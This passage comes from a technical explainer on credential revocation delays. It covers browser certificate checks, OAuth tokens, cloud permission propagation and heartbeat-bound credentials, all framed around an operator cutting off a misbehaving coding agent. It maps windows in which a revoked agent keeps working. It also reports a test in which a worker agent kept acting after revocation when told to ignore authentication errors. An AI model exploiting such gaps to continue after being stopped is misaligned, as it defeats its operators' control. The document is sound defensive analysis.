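Coverage is the same in every row. The savings come entirely from sending fewer snapshots, because the calculation assumes that an update covering twice the time is twice as big. For the full release, Mozilla chose 12-hour updates and 45-day snapshots, which come to about 300 kB a day in practice. Chrome's list is about twice that size. Schanck estimated that Google could use clubcards to deliver all key-compromise revocations in about 5 kB a day.

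CRLite looks up revocations on the device, so no certificate authority learns which sites someone visits. In an experiment with Firefox 130, it also cut the average time to set up a secure connection from 172 to 143 milliseconds, mainly by avoiding queries to responders.

The exposure window can still be longer than 12 hours, because the authority has to publish the revocation and the aggregator has to collect it before Mozilla can send an update. A new certificate may also take a day to appear in the logs, and the filters can't cover it until then. In Firefox Nightly, a preview version, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside the filters, probably new ones or ones from private authorities, and the remaining 2% came from browsers that had no filter files. In a case discussed on Hacker News in 2025, Firefox accepted a certificate about five days after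 its revocation, apparently because the aggregator had fallen behind in reading two of the logs.

### The gap during the changeover

Mozilla's first attempt at CRLite stalled because the downloads were too large. By mid-2024 they would have been about 26 MB every ten days. The clubcard design solved this, and *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) suggests that Let's Encrypt's plan to abandon OCSP may have pushed Mozilla to finish the work. CRLite reached all desktop users with Firefox 137 in April 2025.

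From 7 May, new Let's Encrypt certificates no longer contained a responder's address. Nine days later, a user reported in Mozilla's public bug tracker, under *Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism*, that Firefox 138 was accepting a test site whose certificate lacked this address and had been invalid since 7 May. The user assumed that Mozilla hadn't started enforcing CRLite. A developer replied that Firefox already enforced it for such certificates, and that the filter files were probably missing. Firefox downloaded them only when the browser was idle, and the user had waited just five minutes in a fresh installation. Once the files had arrived, Firefox blocked the site.

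Larisch and colleagues expected CRLite to let browsers hard-fail, since the revocation data would already be on the device. Firefox evidently still soft-failed when the data was missing. This is a much smaller weakness than OCSP's, because an attacker would have to block the files for a long period or find someone who had just installed the browser.

The same user found that Firefox for Android and Firefox 128, an older version with extended support, also accepted the certificate. The mail program Thunderbird had no filter files. Mozilla turned on filter downloads for Android in version 145, according to its *Enable CRLite on mobile*. So for several months, Firefox could block a site on someone's laptop but still open it on their phone.

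Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* says that only Firefox offers comprehensive revocation checking. Mozilla has an interest in saying so, but APNIC also says that Chrome makes no OCSP queries and relies on its partial list. Safari did make OCSP queries in APNIC's tests, but these can't detect revocations by Let's Encrypt, which no longer runs any OCSP responders. Firefox therefore appears to be the only major browser that checks ordinary certificates against nearly all published revocations.

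### Controlling the verifier

Must-Staple needed website owners, server developers and browser makers to act together, and they didn't. CRLite needed much less cooperation because Mozilla controls Firefox, so it could change how the browser checks certificates and send the filters to every user through an existing channel. Mozilla also had some power over certificate authorities, which must disclose their revocation lists if they want Firefox to trust their certificates. APNIC calls revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world", but the delay in revocation for an up-to-date copy of Firefox is usually closer to half a day.

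Half a day is still long enough for the coding agent to make 43,200 requests at one a second. But distributing revocations is easier for its code host than for Mozilla. The host issues the repository tokens itself, so it doesn't need public logs to find them, and it runs the servers that check them. If each entry took 38 bytes, the average in the 2015 lists, a list of 1,000 revoked tokens would be only 38 kB, and the host could send it to its servers every minute. The software company can ask for a token to be revoked, but the host decides how quickly its servers get the update and how long they may rely on a stored copy of the old permissions.

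## Access tokens and the delay before a withdrawal takes effect

When the coding agent opens a file on the code host, it sends its repository token with the request, and one of the host's servers accepts or rejects the token. Some servers look up the token's current status every time. Others read only the token's contents, so they can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

### How an agent gets its tokens

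OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens, treats an agent like any other program requesting access to someone's account. It calls the issuer the "authorization server" and the verifier the "resource server". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect language models to outside tools, launched without any authentication. South describes how its developers later chose OAuth 2.1, a newer edition of the standard.

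For the coding agent, the process is roughly this:

1. The agent's software sends a developer at the company to the code host's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The developer logs in and approves the list, and the issuer sends the software a one-time code.
3. The software exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token. Under OAuth 2.1 it must also prove that it made the original request, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
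4. The agent sends the access token with each request to the host.
5. When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token.

The refresh token lets the agent keep working after the developer has gone home. In Microsoft's services, a refresh token typically lasts 14 days or more and an access token 60 to 90 minutes (Mohammad, 2024, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*), so a program has to renew its access about once an hour. Agents need refresh tokens more than most programs do because, as South points out, a long task can outlast its first access token.

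Each renewal also gives the issuer a chance to refuse. Only the issuer has to check a refresh token, so revoking one takes effect as soon as the issuer's servers record it. An access token is harder to revoke because the servers that check it may never contact the issuer.

### Reading a token or looking it up

An access token can be a random string that means nothing by itself. The verifier then has to ask the issuer or search a shared database to learn whose token it is and what it permits. The same check shows whether the issuer has revoked the token.

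Or the token can be self-contained. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the usual format. A signed token has three parts, separated by dots: a header that names the signature method, a set of claims, and the signature. The claims can include who issued the token, whom it concerns, which service it is for and when it expires. In the standard's example, the issuer is "joe" and the token expires on 22 March 2011.

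As with a certificate, the verifier can check the signature by itself, using a key it already has. The check is fast and works even when the issuer is down.

A verifier that only validates the token itself won't learn that it has been revoked. Jones and colleagues set out a ten-step validation procedure that covers the token's format, header and signature, but it doesn't include checking whether the issuer has revoked the token. Verifiers must refuse a token after its expiry time, though they may allow a few minutes for differences between clocks. But the expiry time is optional. If a token has none, and the verifier checks nothing else, the token will work until the issuer replaces its signing key, which would invalidate everybody else's tokens too.

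Engineers once proposed a token revocation list that verifiers could download, much as browsers download lists of revoked certificates. The draft expired without becoming a standard, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) is a standard that specifies how a verifier sends a token to its issuer and learns whether the token is active. The reply can also list the token's permissions, the person who approved it and its expiry time. Before replying, the issuer must make every check that applies, including whether it has revoked the token. Verifiers have to identify themselves, which stops strangers from testing guessed tokens. An issuer that needs more information to decide should reply that the token is inactive, which is safer than what the browsers did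 when they accepted a certificate after the responder answered "unknown".

The verifier may store and reuse the reply, and Richer leaves the storage time to whoever runs the system. The only fixed limit is the token's expiry time, if the reply includes it. The token in Richer's example lasts 6,000 seconds (100 minutes). A verifier that stored the reply when the token was new, and kept it as long as the standard allows, could accept the token for up to 100 minutes after its revocation, so looking it up would have been no better than reading a signed token.

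The less time a server stores each reply, the more queries it sends the issuer. If an agent makes one request a second to a single server, that server sends the issuer 3,600 queries an hour if it stores no replies, and 60 if it keeps each reply for a minute. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services store no replies. The standard doesn't specify what verifiers should do when the issuer fails to reply, so they face the same choice between soft-fail and hard-fail as browsers did.

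Some large providers don't offer lookups. Entra, the identity service that issues tokens for Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud, uses signed tokens and has no introspection service. According to Insinuator, Microsoft's reason is that an extra query for every request would be too expensive at its scale.

### What a revocation request does

The standard for revoking tokens, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When an issuer that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval. If someone revokes an access token, the issuer can choose whether to revoke the refresh token too.

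Suppose the coding agent renews its access token at 10:00, and the token lasts an hour. At 10:10 the company revokes the refresh token, and the issuer also marks the access token as invalid. What happens next depends on the code host's servers:

- If they look up the token for every request, the agent's next request fails.
- If they store each reply for five minutes, the token stops working by 10:15 at the latest.
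- If they only read the signed token, it works until 11:00. At one request a second, the agent can make 3,000 more requests.

In all three cases, the agent can't get another access token from that refresh token.

Revoking only the access token may stop the agent only briefly. Its next request may fail, but software that uses OAuth normally responds to a refused token by asking for a new one. If the refresh token is still valid, the agent could resume work within a second without doing anything unusual. An operator therefore needs to revoke the refresh token, or the whole approval, and also find out how long the current access token will last.

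The issuer's response can also mislead an operator. The issuer sends the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received one that was already invalid, because the token doesn't work in either case. But an operator who pastes in an old token by mistake will see that success code while the current token keeps working. If the issuer replies that its service is unavailable, the sender must assume the token still exists and try again later.

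Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the token revocation standard mainly for apps that cancel their own tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls the app. The program that holds the token makes the request, and the issuer checks that the token belongs to that program. A company that wants to stop its agent would more likely use the issuer's administration page. The standard leaves it to each issuer to decide how that page works.

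Entra doesn't support the standard revocation request either. An administrator who suspects an attack can disable the account and revoke its refresh tokens, but according to Insinuator, an access token already in use can keep working for up to 90 minutes. In earlier tests by Fabian Bader, a security researcher, some ordinary access tokens stopped working early when an administrator deleted or disabled the account, though he took only one series of measurements.

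### Permissions that change slowly

The coding agent's cloud role works differently. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, the agent gets temporary credentials that stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks their permissions every time the agent uses them, as its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. An administrator can therefore remove all the permissions without cancelling the credentials. The agent's requests fail once the change has reached the servers that check permissions.

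A change made in one AWS data centre takes time to reach the others around the world. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* calls this "eventual consistency". The delay comes partly from copying data between servers and regions, and partly from servers that keep using a stored copy until it times out. AWS gives no maximum, and elsewhere says only that policy updates "might take a few minutes". It advises customers to verify that a change has arrived before they depend on it.

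A session with an AWS role lasts an hour by default, and customers can extend this to 12 hours, according to the AWS security blog. If credentials leak, an administrator can press a button that revokes all of the role's active sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button attaches a rule to the role denying every action to sessions that began before a cut-off time. The cut-off is set about 30 seconds after the button is pressed, to catch sessions that begin while the rule is still spreading through AWS's systems. The administrator doesn't need to know which sessions exist or who has copies of the credentials.

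Old sessions can keep working after the 30 seconds have passed. If the rule takes two minutes to reach a region, an old session can still work there for two minutes. The button also affects every user of the role, and it doesn't prevent anyone from starting a new session after the cut-off. That makes sense when a thief has copied a session, because the legitimate users can log in again and the thief can't. To stop the agent itself, the company also has to remove the agent's permission to use the role.

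AWS lets customers deny access to a single agent if they attached a label, called the source identity, when the agent's session started. The label can't change during the session, and it carries over if the agent uses one role to obtain another. The customer can then write a rule that denies access to sessions with that label without affecting anyone else. The customer also has to check permissions attached to the resources themselves. A storage area may have its own list of permitted users, and removing permissions from the role doesn't change that list.

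In December 2023 the system for distributing these changes slowed down. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023), a copy of AWS's status notices, records delays for new and recently changed users, credentials, roles and policies. Existing ones worked normally. For most customers this was the least harmful kind of failure, since their services stayed up. But adding a rule that denies access is also a policy change, so an operator trying to stop an agent during those hours would probably have had to wait while the agent's existing permissions kept working.

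Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives more specific estimates. A policy change typically takes two minutes to spread, but can take seven minutes or longer. Removing someone from a group that has permissions typically takes several minutes to take effect, but can take hours or longer. Changes to a group inside another group are generally slower still. Adding someone to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them.

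Many companies manage permissions through groups because it is tidier than editing each account, so they might naturally put all their agents in one group. Removing an agent from that group to stop it could take hours to take effect, by Google's estimates. A policy that denies access to the agent directly should take effect sooner.

### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft first tried to shorten the delay by giving its access tokens shorter lifetimes, but found that this made its services less reliable and didn't remove the risk. It then built a channel through which Entra can notify other services about changes to an account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists the events that trigger a notice:

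- someone deletes or disables the account;
- someone changes or resets its password;
- someone turns on multifactor authentication for the user;
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens;
- Entra's monitoring finds a high risk that someone has taken over the account.

Suppose the coding agent reads its mail through Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. An administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens, and Entra sends a notice to Exchange. When the agent next presents its access token, Exchange checks the signature and expiry as before, and also whether it has received a notice about that account. Because it has, it refuses the token and sends the agent's software back to Entra, which requires a new login. The software has to be written to handle this reply, because older programs were built on the assumption that a token works until it expires.

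Microsoft aims for "near real time" but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Rules about network location take effect instantly because the service can check where a request comes from without waiting for a notice. Changes to group membership and access policies can take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. When a change is urgent, Microsoft recommends also revoking the user's sessions.

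ERNW's researchers measured the delay at four Microsoft services. They triggered each event three times and repeated a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator explicitly revoked the tokens. Microsoft Graph, a common gateway to many of the company's services, took a few seconds in some runs and several minutes in others for the same event. Three runs aren't enough for a reliable average, but the results were well within Microsoft's 15-minute limit.

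The small number of services that support continuous access evaluation is a bigger problem than its speed. According to Insinuator, the researchers requested tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services and could read the tokens for 740. Only 33 of those 740 services, about 4.5%, supported continuous access evaluation. The services without it included Azure Resource Manager, which controls Azure's servers, and Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Even when a service supports it, the program requesting a token has to ask for one of this type, and some of Microsoft's own programs often didn't. Administrators can see in their login records which tokens the system covers. Outside companies can't connect their own services to Microsoft's channel because it has no public interface.

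Tokens under this system can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, since notices now do the work that expiry used to do. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the notices arriving. If an agent renews its token only when the old one expires, and the operator revokes its access at a random moment, the token has on average half its life left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 840 minutes for a 28-hour token. Let m be the chance that the notice never takes effect, and suppose that it otherwise takes five minutes. Then the average exposure window for the longer token, in minutes, is:

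840 × m + 5 × (1 − m)

The 28-hour token has an average delay below the one-hour token's 30 minutes only if at least about 97% of revocations get through. Its worst case is 28 hours instead of one. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services, and administrators can prevent it by setting how often users must log in again.

The listed events also suit agents poorly, because they all concern a user's account and none is specific to a misbehaving agent. If the agent works through a developer's account, an administrator can stop it by revoking all of the developer's refresh tokens, but this also logs the developer out.

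Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code host, recently added the system. Before that, someone could keep using the host for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their account. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, announced the change in August, and Microsoft planned to extend it to all customers by mid-December.

The following table compares the delays that the three providers state in their documentation.

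| What the operator revokes | Who must learn of it | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra: an account's access, with an ordinary token | Nobody, because the token has to expire | Up to one hour by default |
| Entra: an account's access, with continuous access evaluation | Each service that accepts the token | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| Entra: membership of a group, or access under a changed policy | Each service that accepts the token | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates |
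| AWS: permissions in a policy | AWS servers in every region | Possibly a few minutes |
| AWS: existing sessions of a role | AWS servers in every region | "Immediately", with a cut-off about 30 seconds ahead |
| Google Cloud: permissions in a policy | Google's servers | Typically two minutes, potentially seven or longer |
| Google Cloud: membership of a group | Google's servers | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |

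Few of these figures are firm limits. Google's estimates end in "or longer", and AWS gives no maximum, so an operator can't use them to calculate the longest time a revoked credential might keep working. The operator can test a revocation by making a harmless request with the old credential, but a refusal shows only that one server has received the change. Repeating the test in every region where the agent works would give better evidence.

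### Shared Signals

Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that immediately revoking a self-contained token would require communication between the issuer and the verifier, and that no standard for this existed. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced in September that it had approved three specifications that provide one. The main one, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025), defines how organisations send each other notices about security events. The second, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes to a session and is the basis of Microsoft's system. The third covers changes to an account, such as a stolen password.

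The framework calls the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. Suppose the software company manages all its accounts through one identity provider, which the code host trusts for logins. When an administrator disables the agent's account, the identity provider creates a signed "session revoked" event that names the account and adds it to a stream it has set up with the code host. The provider can push the event straight away, or the host can poll the stream at intervals. The host then has to end the agent's sessions and refuse its tokens. Other systems can be transmitters too. A tool that manages company laptops might report that one of them no longer meets security rules, and an application might report strange behaviour back to the identity provider. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a transmitter that revokes sessions automatically when a person's status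 changes, as it might when an employee leaves.

Sending revocation events takes much less work than looking up every token, because the issuer sends one message per revocation to each receiver instead of answering a query for each request. But failures are easier to detect with queries, because an unanswered query indicates a problem, while a period without events usually means that nothing has been revoked.

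A service that never subscribed gets no notice of a revocation, so the agent's token works there until it expires. A service that has subscribed can still miss events if its stream isn't running. According to a contributor to the OpenID Foundation's *openid/sharedsignals* (2025), where developers discuss the specifications, the sender holds new events in a queue while a stream is paused but doesn't queue them while it is disabled. A revocation during a pause would therefore arrive late, and one made while the stream was disabled might never arrive.

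A receiver that polls a paused stream gets an empty list, the same response it gets when there are no new events. In the same discussions at the OpenID Foundation, another contributor pointed out that a sender must announce when it changes a stream's status on its own initiative. Receivers can also ask for the status, or request a test event and see whether it arrives. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a draft by Tulshibagwale and Deshpande (2026), requires support for both checks.

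If a test event doesn't arrive, the receiver must either accept tokens as usual or refuse them until the stream recovers. For an agent that can spend money, refusing is probably better, since a delayed payment usually does less harm than an unauthorised one. A test event that does arrive shows only that the notice can reach the receiver. A code host might receive the event at one server but fail to pass it on to the hundreds of others that check tokens, which would then miss it like the isolated receiver in Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment.

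Adoption has grown, mostly among companies that sell identity and security products. Nine of them, including Google, IBM, Okta and SailPoint, showed working versions at a conference in London in 2025 (Biometric Update, *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals*). That October, developers used the final specifications for the first time to test their products against each other's (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). In December, Tulshibagwale (2025) also named Apple and the device-management company Jamf as adopters in *Why CAEP matters now*. He co-chairs the group that wrote the specifications and works for a company that sells products based on them, so he has reason to emphasise the progress. None of these sources measures how many services would act on a revocation event.

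A company on the list of adopters may also support only some of the events. In January 2026, Kolide's *SSF Streams* offered receivers only one type of security event, a change in whether a device meets the rules. Receivers can use that event to block an infected laptop, but it wouldn't notify a code host that an administrator had revoked an agent's session.

The interoperability profile should make such gaps rarer by specifying what every sender and receiver must support, but it has been delayed. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened the last stage of review in July. In September the working group decided to change the text and restart the reviews, which take at least 75 days. Until the profile is final, the software company has to ask each of its code host, cloud provider, mail provider and bank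 whether they receive revocation events and how soon they act on them.

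## Short lifetimes as a substitute for revocation

An operator can avoid the need for revocation notices by granting authority that expires unless the issuer renews it. Suppose the coding agent's repository token lasts five minutes. To stop the agent, the company has the issuer refuse the next renewal, and the token stops working within five minutes. No one has to notify the code host's servers, because they already check each token's expiry time against their own clocks.

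The exposure window can't be longer than the token's lifetime, apart from clock errors. But the agent has to renew the token at least 12 times an hour and stops working whenever it can't do so.

### The web's move to shorter certificates

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) applies this idea to websites. It cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. Apple proposed the change. Voting ended on 11 April 2025 with 25 certificate authorities in favour, five abstaining and none against. The four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) all supported it.

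Let's Encrypt was already well below the limit. Its certificates have lasted 90 days since it launched, when three years was normal, according to Helme's *The First Reduction in Their History* (2026). It will now shorten them ahead of the industry's schedule, starting with the change announced in its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

| For certificates issued from | Maximum under the industry's rules | Let's Encrypt's default |
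|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

One of the ballot's main arguments was that revocation is unreliable, partly because authorities don't consistently revoke on time even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. The ballot called validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". The browser reads the expiry date from the certificate itself, so an attacker can't block this check. The check can give the wrong result if the visitor's computer has the wrong time, but that is a much smaller problem.

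Expiry also covers cases in which nobody thinks to revoke a certificate. A company that sells its web address, for example, may still hold a valid certificate for it. According to the ballot, the facts in a certificate become less trustworthy with age, and a short lifetime limits this without anyone having to act. Short lifetimes also reduce the need for revocation lists, because fewer certificates are revoked before they expire and the revoked ones expire sooner. The ballot therefore presented expiry as a complement to revocation.

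The authorities that abstained mostly agreed with shortening certificate lifetimes but doubted the last step, from 100 days to 47. In Helme's account of the vote, the Taiwanese authority TWCA called that drop "too drastic" and said nobody could show users how risky 100 days would be. IdenTrust was unconvinced that shorter lifetimes would help for certificates that also identify the organisation behind a site. The Japanese authority SECOM could not justify the cost of going below 90 days. Helme answered that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days, so site owners should automate it anyway.

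TWCA has a point about stolen keys. The ballot didn't estimate how many attacks the shorter limit would prevent, and a thief can do a lot of harm in a few days. Site owners also renew early, usually about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, so the certificate in use usually has at least a third of its life left. If a thief copies the key at a random moment, the certificate has on average two thirds of its life left, or about 31 days for a 47-day certificate. The limit will help most where the danger grows slowly, as with the sold web address.

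### Certificates that last six days

Site owners who want more protection can already get shorter-lived certificates. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) announced in January that any Let's Encrypt user could request certificates valid for 160 hours, a little over six days. Helme reported that Google Trust Services lets owners choose the number of days. Let's Encrypt (2026) has offered 45-day certificates to early adopters since May 2026.

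With a 160-hour certificate, the thief in the example above would have about four and a half days on average. This is comparable to OCSP when it worked, since a browser could rely on a stored "good" answer for about a week. The 160-hour certificate gives that protection in every browser that checks dates, including those that never checked revocation. But the owner has to create a new key at each renewal, because certificates are public and a thief with a key still in use could present the new certificate.

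McPherrin wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plans to make six-day certificates the default, because not every site has automated its renewals and some owners aren't comfortable with such a short lifetime.

### Heartbeat credentials

A six-day credential lifetime is too long when an agent has begun deleting files. An operator could issue tokens that last seconds, but every agent would then have to contact the issuer every few seconds. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the issuer doesn't take part in renewals. A parent agent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, to prove that it is still running. Its sub-agents can act only if they attach a recent heartbeat to each request.

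The idea comes from leases, which are rights that expire after a fixed term unless the holder renews them. Gray and Cheriton described them in 1989 as a way to keep copies of shared files consistent. In the systems Deochake compares, a central service keeps track of the leases, whereas a heartbeat is a signed message that any verifier can check by itself.

In the running example, the main coding agent is the parent and the sub-agent that runs tests is the child. Suppose the verifier is a gateway the company runs in front of its servers.

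1. Before work starts, the main agent creates a key for the sub-agent and issues it a credential tied to the main agent's own heartbeat key. The gateway stores the public part of that heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the main agent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends the result, the heartbeat, to the sub-agent.
3. When the sub-agent makes a request, the gateway sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
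4. The gateway compares the heartbeat's interval number with its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old. Otherwise it checks both signatures and confirms that the credential belongs to this parent.

To cut off the sub-agent, the company stops the main agent. The sub-agent can't produce heartbeats itself, because it doesn't have the main agent's private key, and the last one it received soon becomes too old. Nobody has to reach the sub-agent or the gateway, and the sub-agent doesn't have to cooperate.

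### The bound

Deochake proves that the exposure window W satisfies

W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

- Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat that the verifier will accept. Deochake uses 30 seconds.
- Δh is the time between heartbeats. Deochake recommends 10 seconds.
- ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's.

If the clocks agree, the window is at most 40 seconds. The Δh appears because the verifier counts whole intervals. Suppose the main agent signs a heartbeat for the interval that starts at 12:00:00. The gateway accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old, so it accepts this one until 12:00:40. The sub-agent can continue for 40 seconds if the company stops the main agent just after 12:00:00, but for only 31 seconds if the company stops it at 12:00:09. With these settings, Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds in one test and 40 seconds in another.

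A slow clock at the verifier makes old heartbeats look newer. When Deochake set the verifier's clock 30 seconds behind, the window grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens the window, but one more than 30 seconds ahead makes the verifier reject agents that are still authorised. The scheme therefore depends on accurate clocks instead of a reliable connection. That trade is sensible for most data centres, because ordinary time synchronisation keeps clocks within a tenth of a second.

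Other designs handle clocks differently. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which each machine counts its lease from when it sends its heartbeat, then subtracts a safety margin. A slow reply from the coordinators therefore leaves the machine with less time. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends that any system relying on expiry state which clocks it trusts and how far they may differ.

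### Comparing heartbeats with one-hour tokens

Deochake reports a 90-fold reduction in the exposure window compared with OAuth. The baseline is an access token that lasts an hour:

3,600 seconds ÷ 40 seconds = 90

An agent that makes one call every two seconds could make 1,800 calls in the hour but only 20 in 40 seconds.

The one-hour baseline assumes that the verifier never checks the token's status and that the issuer granted the token just before the revocation. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average delay falls from 30 minutes to about 35 seconds, so the reduction is closer to 50-fold. Compared with credentials that last five minutes, the worst case is only 7.5 times shorter.

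A verifier that looks up every token with the issuer would refuse a revoked agent's next call, stopping it sooner than heartbeats would. Heartbeats are more useful when the verifier can't reach the issuer. Deochake says that lookups then fail open, accepting the token, but a verifier can also hard-fail, refusing it. That would stop the revoked agent at once, along with every other agent whose token the verifier had to look up. A gateway using heartbeats could instead keep accepting agents whose parents were still running and refuse the rest.

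The ratio also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. If the company needs ten minutes, the total exposure is 70 minutes with the one-hour token and 10 minutes 40 seconds with heartbeats, which is still a large improvement but less than sevenfold.

### Tests with live agents

Deochake tested the scheme on agents that reviewed code, queried databases and ran commands in an isolated environment. The agents were built on the small model GPT-4o mini, and the tests used tighter settings, with a bound of 20 seconds.

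In one test, five workers were making calls when Deochake killed their parent. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. At that rate they would have made about 14,000 in an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

A larger test had 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the verifiers refused all 48 others within 16 seconds. In a smaller test with three levels, the verifier refused the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound. Deochake counts this as a pass and doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how often the test made a request.

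In another test, a worker was told to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only guardrails, meaning filters on what the model reads and writes, the worker made 20 successful calls after the revocation. With heartbeats, the model still tried to continue, but the verifier refused all ten attempts. This is expected, because the check happens outside the agent and the model's behaviour doesn't affect whether its heartbeat is fresh.

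Heartbeats added only 0.71% to the total time for five typical tasks, raising it from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds. Each check took about 6.5 milliseconds, while each model call took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds. A heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 1,000 sub-agents every ten seconds uses about 17 kB a second.

Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single workstation, simulating the delays and packet loss of long-distance connections. The results support the arithmetic of the bound, but they can't show how often heartbeats would arrive late between real data centres, which Deochake leaves for future work.

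Deochake added the scheme to three styles of agent software with 14 to 18 lines of code each, but every service that receives requests must also check heartbeats. The software company can arrange that only for its own gateway.

### A stolen parent key

The bound doesn't hold if someone steals the parent's heartbeat key. The thief can keep signing fresh heartbeats after the company has stopped the main agent, and verifiers can't tell them from real ones. The company then has to tell every verifier to stop trusting the key, so it again depends on sending notices over a network. Deochake acknowledges that the scheme can't handle this case offline and recommends keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that prevents software from copying it.

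A stolen sub-agent key is less serious because the thief also needs fresh heartbeats from the parent. In Deochake's test, a simulated thief with a sub-agent's key and heartbeat lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation, at the same time as the legitimate sub-agent.

Deochake suggests letting the underlying tokens last much longer, for example 24 hours, because heartbeats now limit their use. Microsoft made a similar trade with its 28-hour tokens. Longer lifetimes work well as long as the new mechanism does, but a thief who gets both the heartbeat key and a sub-agent's key has more time with a 24-hour token than with a one-hour token.

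### Renewal as a point of failure

With short lifetimes, a failure stops a legitimate credential from working, whereas a failure in ordinary revocation usually leaves a revoked one working. Interruptions to issuance have already happened on the web. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) reports that on 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt found that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field, and stopped issuing certificates while it fixed the problem. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026), a copy of the status notices, puts the halt at 18:37 to 21:03 UTC, or 146 minutes.

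The halt probably disrupted few websites, because a site that renews two thirds of the way through a certificate's life has the last third to try again. That leaves 30 days for a 90-day certificate, 15 days for a 45-day one and about 53 hours for a 160-hour one. A one-hour token leaves only 20 minutes, so a halt of the same length at an issuer of such tokens would have stopped every agent that relied on that issuer.

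A second issuer can help. During the halt, the delivery network Cloudflare warned that renewals through Let's Encrypt might fail, but said that certificates from other authorities were unaffected (Pingoru, *Cloudflare incident*, 2026). A website can switch authorities because browsers trust many of them, but the coding agent has no alternative issuer because only the code host can issue its repository token.

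Renewal can also fail because of the holder's own software. Helme expects that many sites renew on a fixed 60-day schedule. Those sites will have four days to spare with 64-day certificates, but they would renew 45-day certificates 15 days after they expire. *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which current renewal programs replaced a 64-day certificate around day 42, while some older setups would have waited until after it expired. The current programs get the renewal date from Let's Encrypt, so they will adapt to later changes without any work by the site's owner.

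### When a lost connection looks like a shutdown

Heartbeats leave far less room for error. A verifier that receives an old heartbeat can't distinguish a parent that the operator has stopped from one whose messages the network has lost. With Deochake's recommended settings, sub-agents stop working after at most 40 seconds without new heartbeats, even if nobody has revoked anything. Deochake calls this "unacceptable for mission-critical workflows".

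Isolated losses rarely cause trouble, because verifiers refuse a sub-agent's requests only after it misses four heartbeats in a row. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals and found that when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. If losses are independent, four in a row should happen only 0.01% of the time. The rest of the refusals probably came at the start of the simulation, when some sub-agents hadn't yet received a first heartbeat. On a real network, losses tend to cluster, and a one-minute outage would stop all the sub-agents it affected.

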